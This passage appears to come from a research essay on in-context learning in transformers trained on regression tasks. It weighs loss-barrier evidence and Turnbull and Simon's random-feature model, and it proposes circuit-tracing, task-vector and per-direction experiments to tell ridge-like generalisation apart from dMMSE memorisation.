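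In the loss-barrier test, only a small barrier separated the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on long task lists from the one trained on unlimited tasks, but the barrier was large below about 2¹³ tasks. Networks trained on long lists were also closer to the unlimited-task network in weight space than those trained on short lists. A network trained on many tasks thus seems to reach much the same solution as a network with nothing to memorize, which is hard to explain if it performs well on new tasks only because it learned its list poorly.

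The barrier is weaker evidence about networks that switch, because it is measured between finished networks, and a single mechanism that had changed enough could also end up across a barrier from where it started. The barrier also doesn't disappear exactly at the task-diversity threshold, which lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for this small network. A large barrier still separates a network trained on 2¹² tasks from the unlimited-task network.

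Turnbull and Simon's random-feature networks show that transience can occur without a loss barrier or a second mechanism. The loss of these networks is convex in the trained weights, so averaging the weights of two solutions can never give a loss above the mean of their two losses. Transformers do have barriers, so this model leaves out something about how they learn, but that could be feature learning rather than a second algorithm.

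### Evidence that would decide the question for regression

The most direct experiment would be to trace circuits in the same regression network twice, once when its predictions are closest to ridge and again after it has memorized. Researchers could then disable the parts of the finished network that had produced the ridge-like predictions. The dMMSE predictions should survive if they come from a separate mechanism, but not if the network memorizes by adding corrections to an earlier ridge-like estimate. Disabling only the parts that developed later would be less informative, because ridge-like behaviour could return under either account.

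Task-vector swaps would also need a different design. Ridge and dMMSE both reduce the context to a single estimate ŵ, so swapping an internal summary between two sequences could change the prediction as expected under either algorithm. A better test would insert a blend of the summaries from two training tasks and vary the proportions. An abrupt jump from one task's predictions to the other's would suggest that later layers look up stored tasks. A smooth change would leave the question open, because the lookup could have happened before the summary formed.

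Outputs could still help if researchers measured them along separate directions of the task space. A network's predictions for final inputs that point in direction u reveal its estimate of w along u. The share of the way it has moved from ridge to dMMSE in that direction is

$$P_u=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\,u\cdot(\hat w_{\text{net}}-\hat w_{\text{ridge}})\;\,u\cdot(\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}-\hat w_{\text{ridge}})\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\big(u\cdot(\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}}-\hat w_{\text{ridge}})\big)^2\big]} .$$

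In a weighted average of the two predictors, P_u equals the weight on dMMSE in every direction. In Turnbull and Simon's account, P_u can differ between directions. Suppose the training list is lopsided along one direction and symmetric along another, where only its tails differ from those of a normal distribution. The third cumulant, which reflects the lopsidedness, enters dMMSE at a lower degree than the fourth, which reflects the tails, so their account predicts that the network should begin to memorize along the lopsided direction first. If P_u rose at the same rate in both directions, learning by degree would be a poor description of transformers. Unequal rates would count against a simple mix of two finished predictors, but a separate, partly trained memorizing circuit could also produce them, so the measurement would be most useful on the same networks as the circuit tracing.
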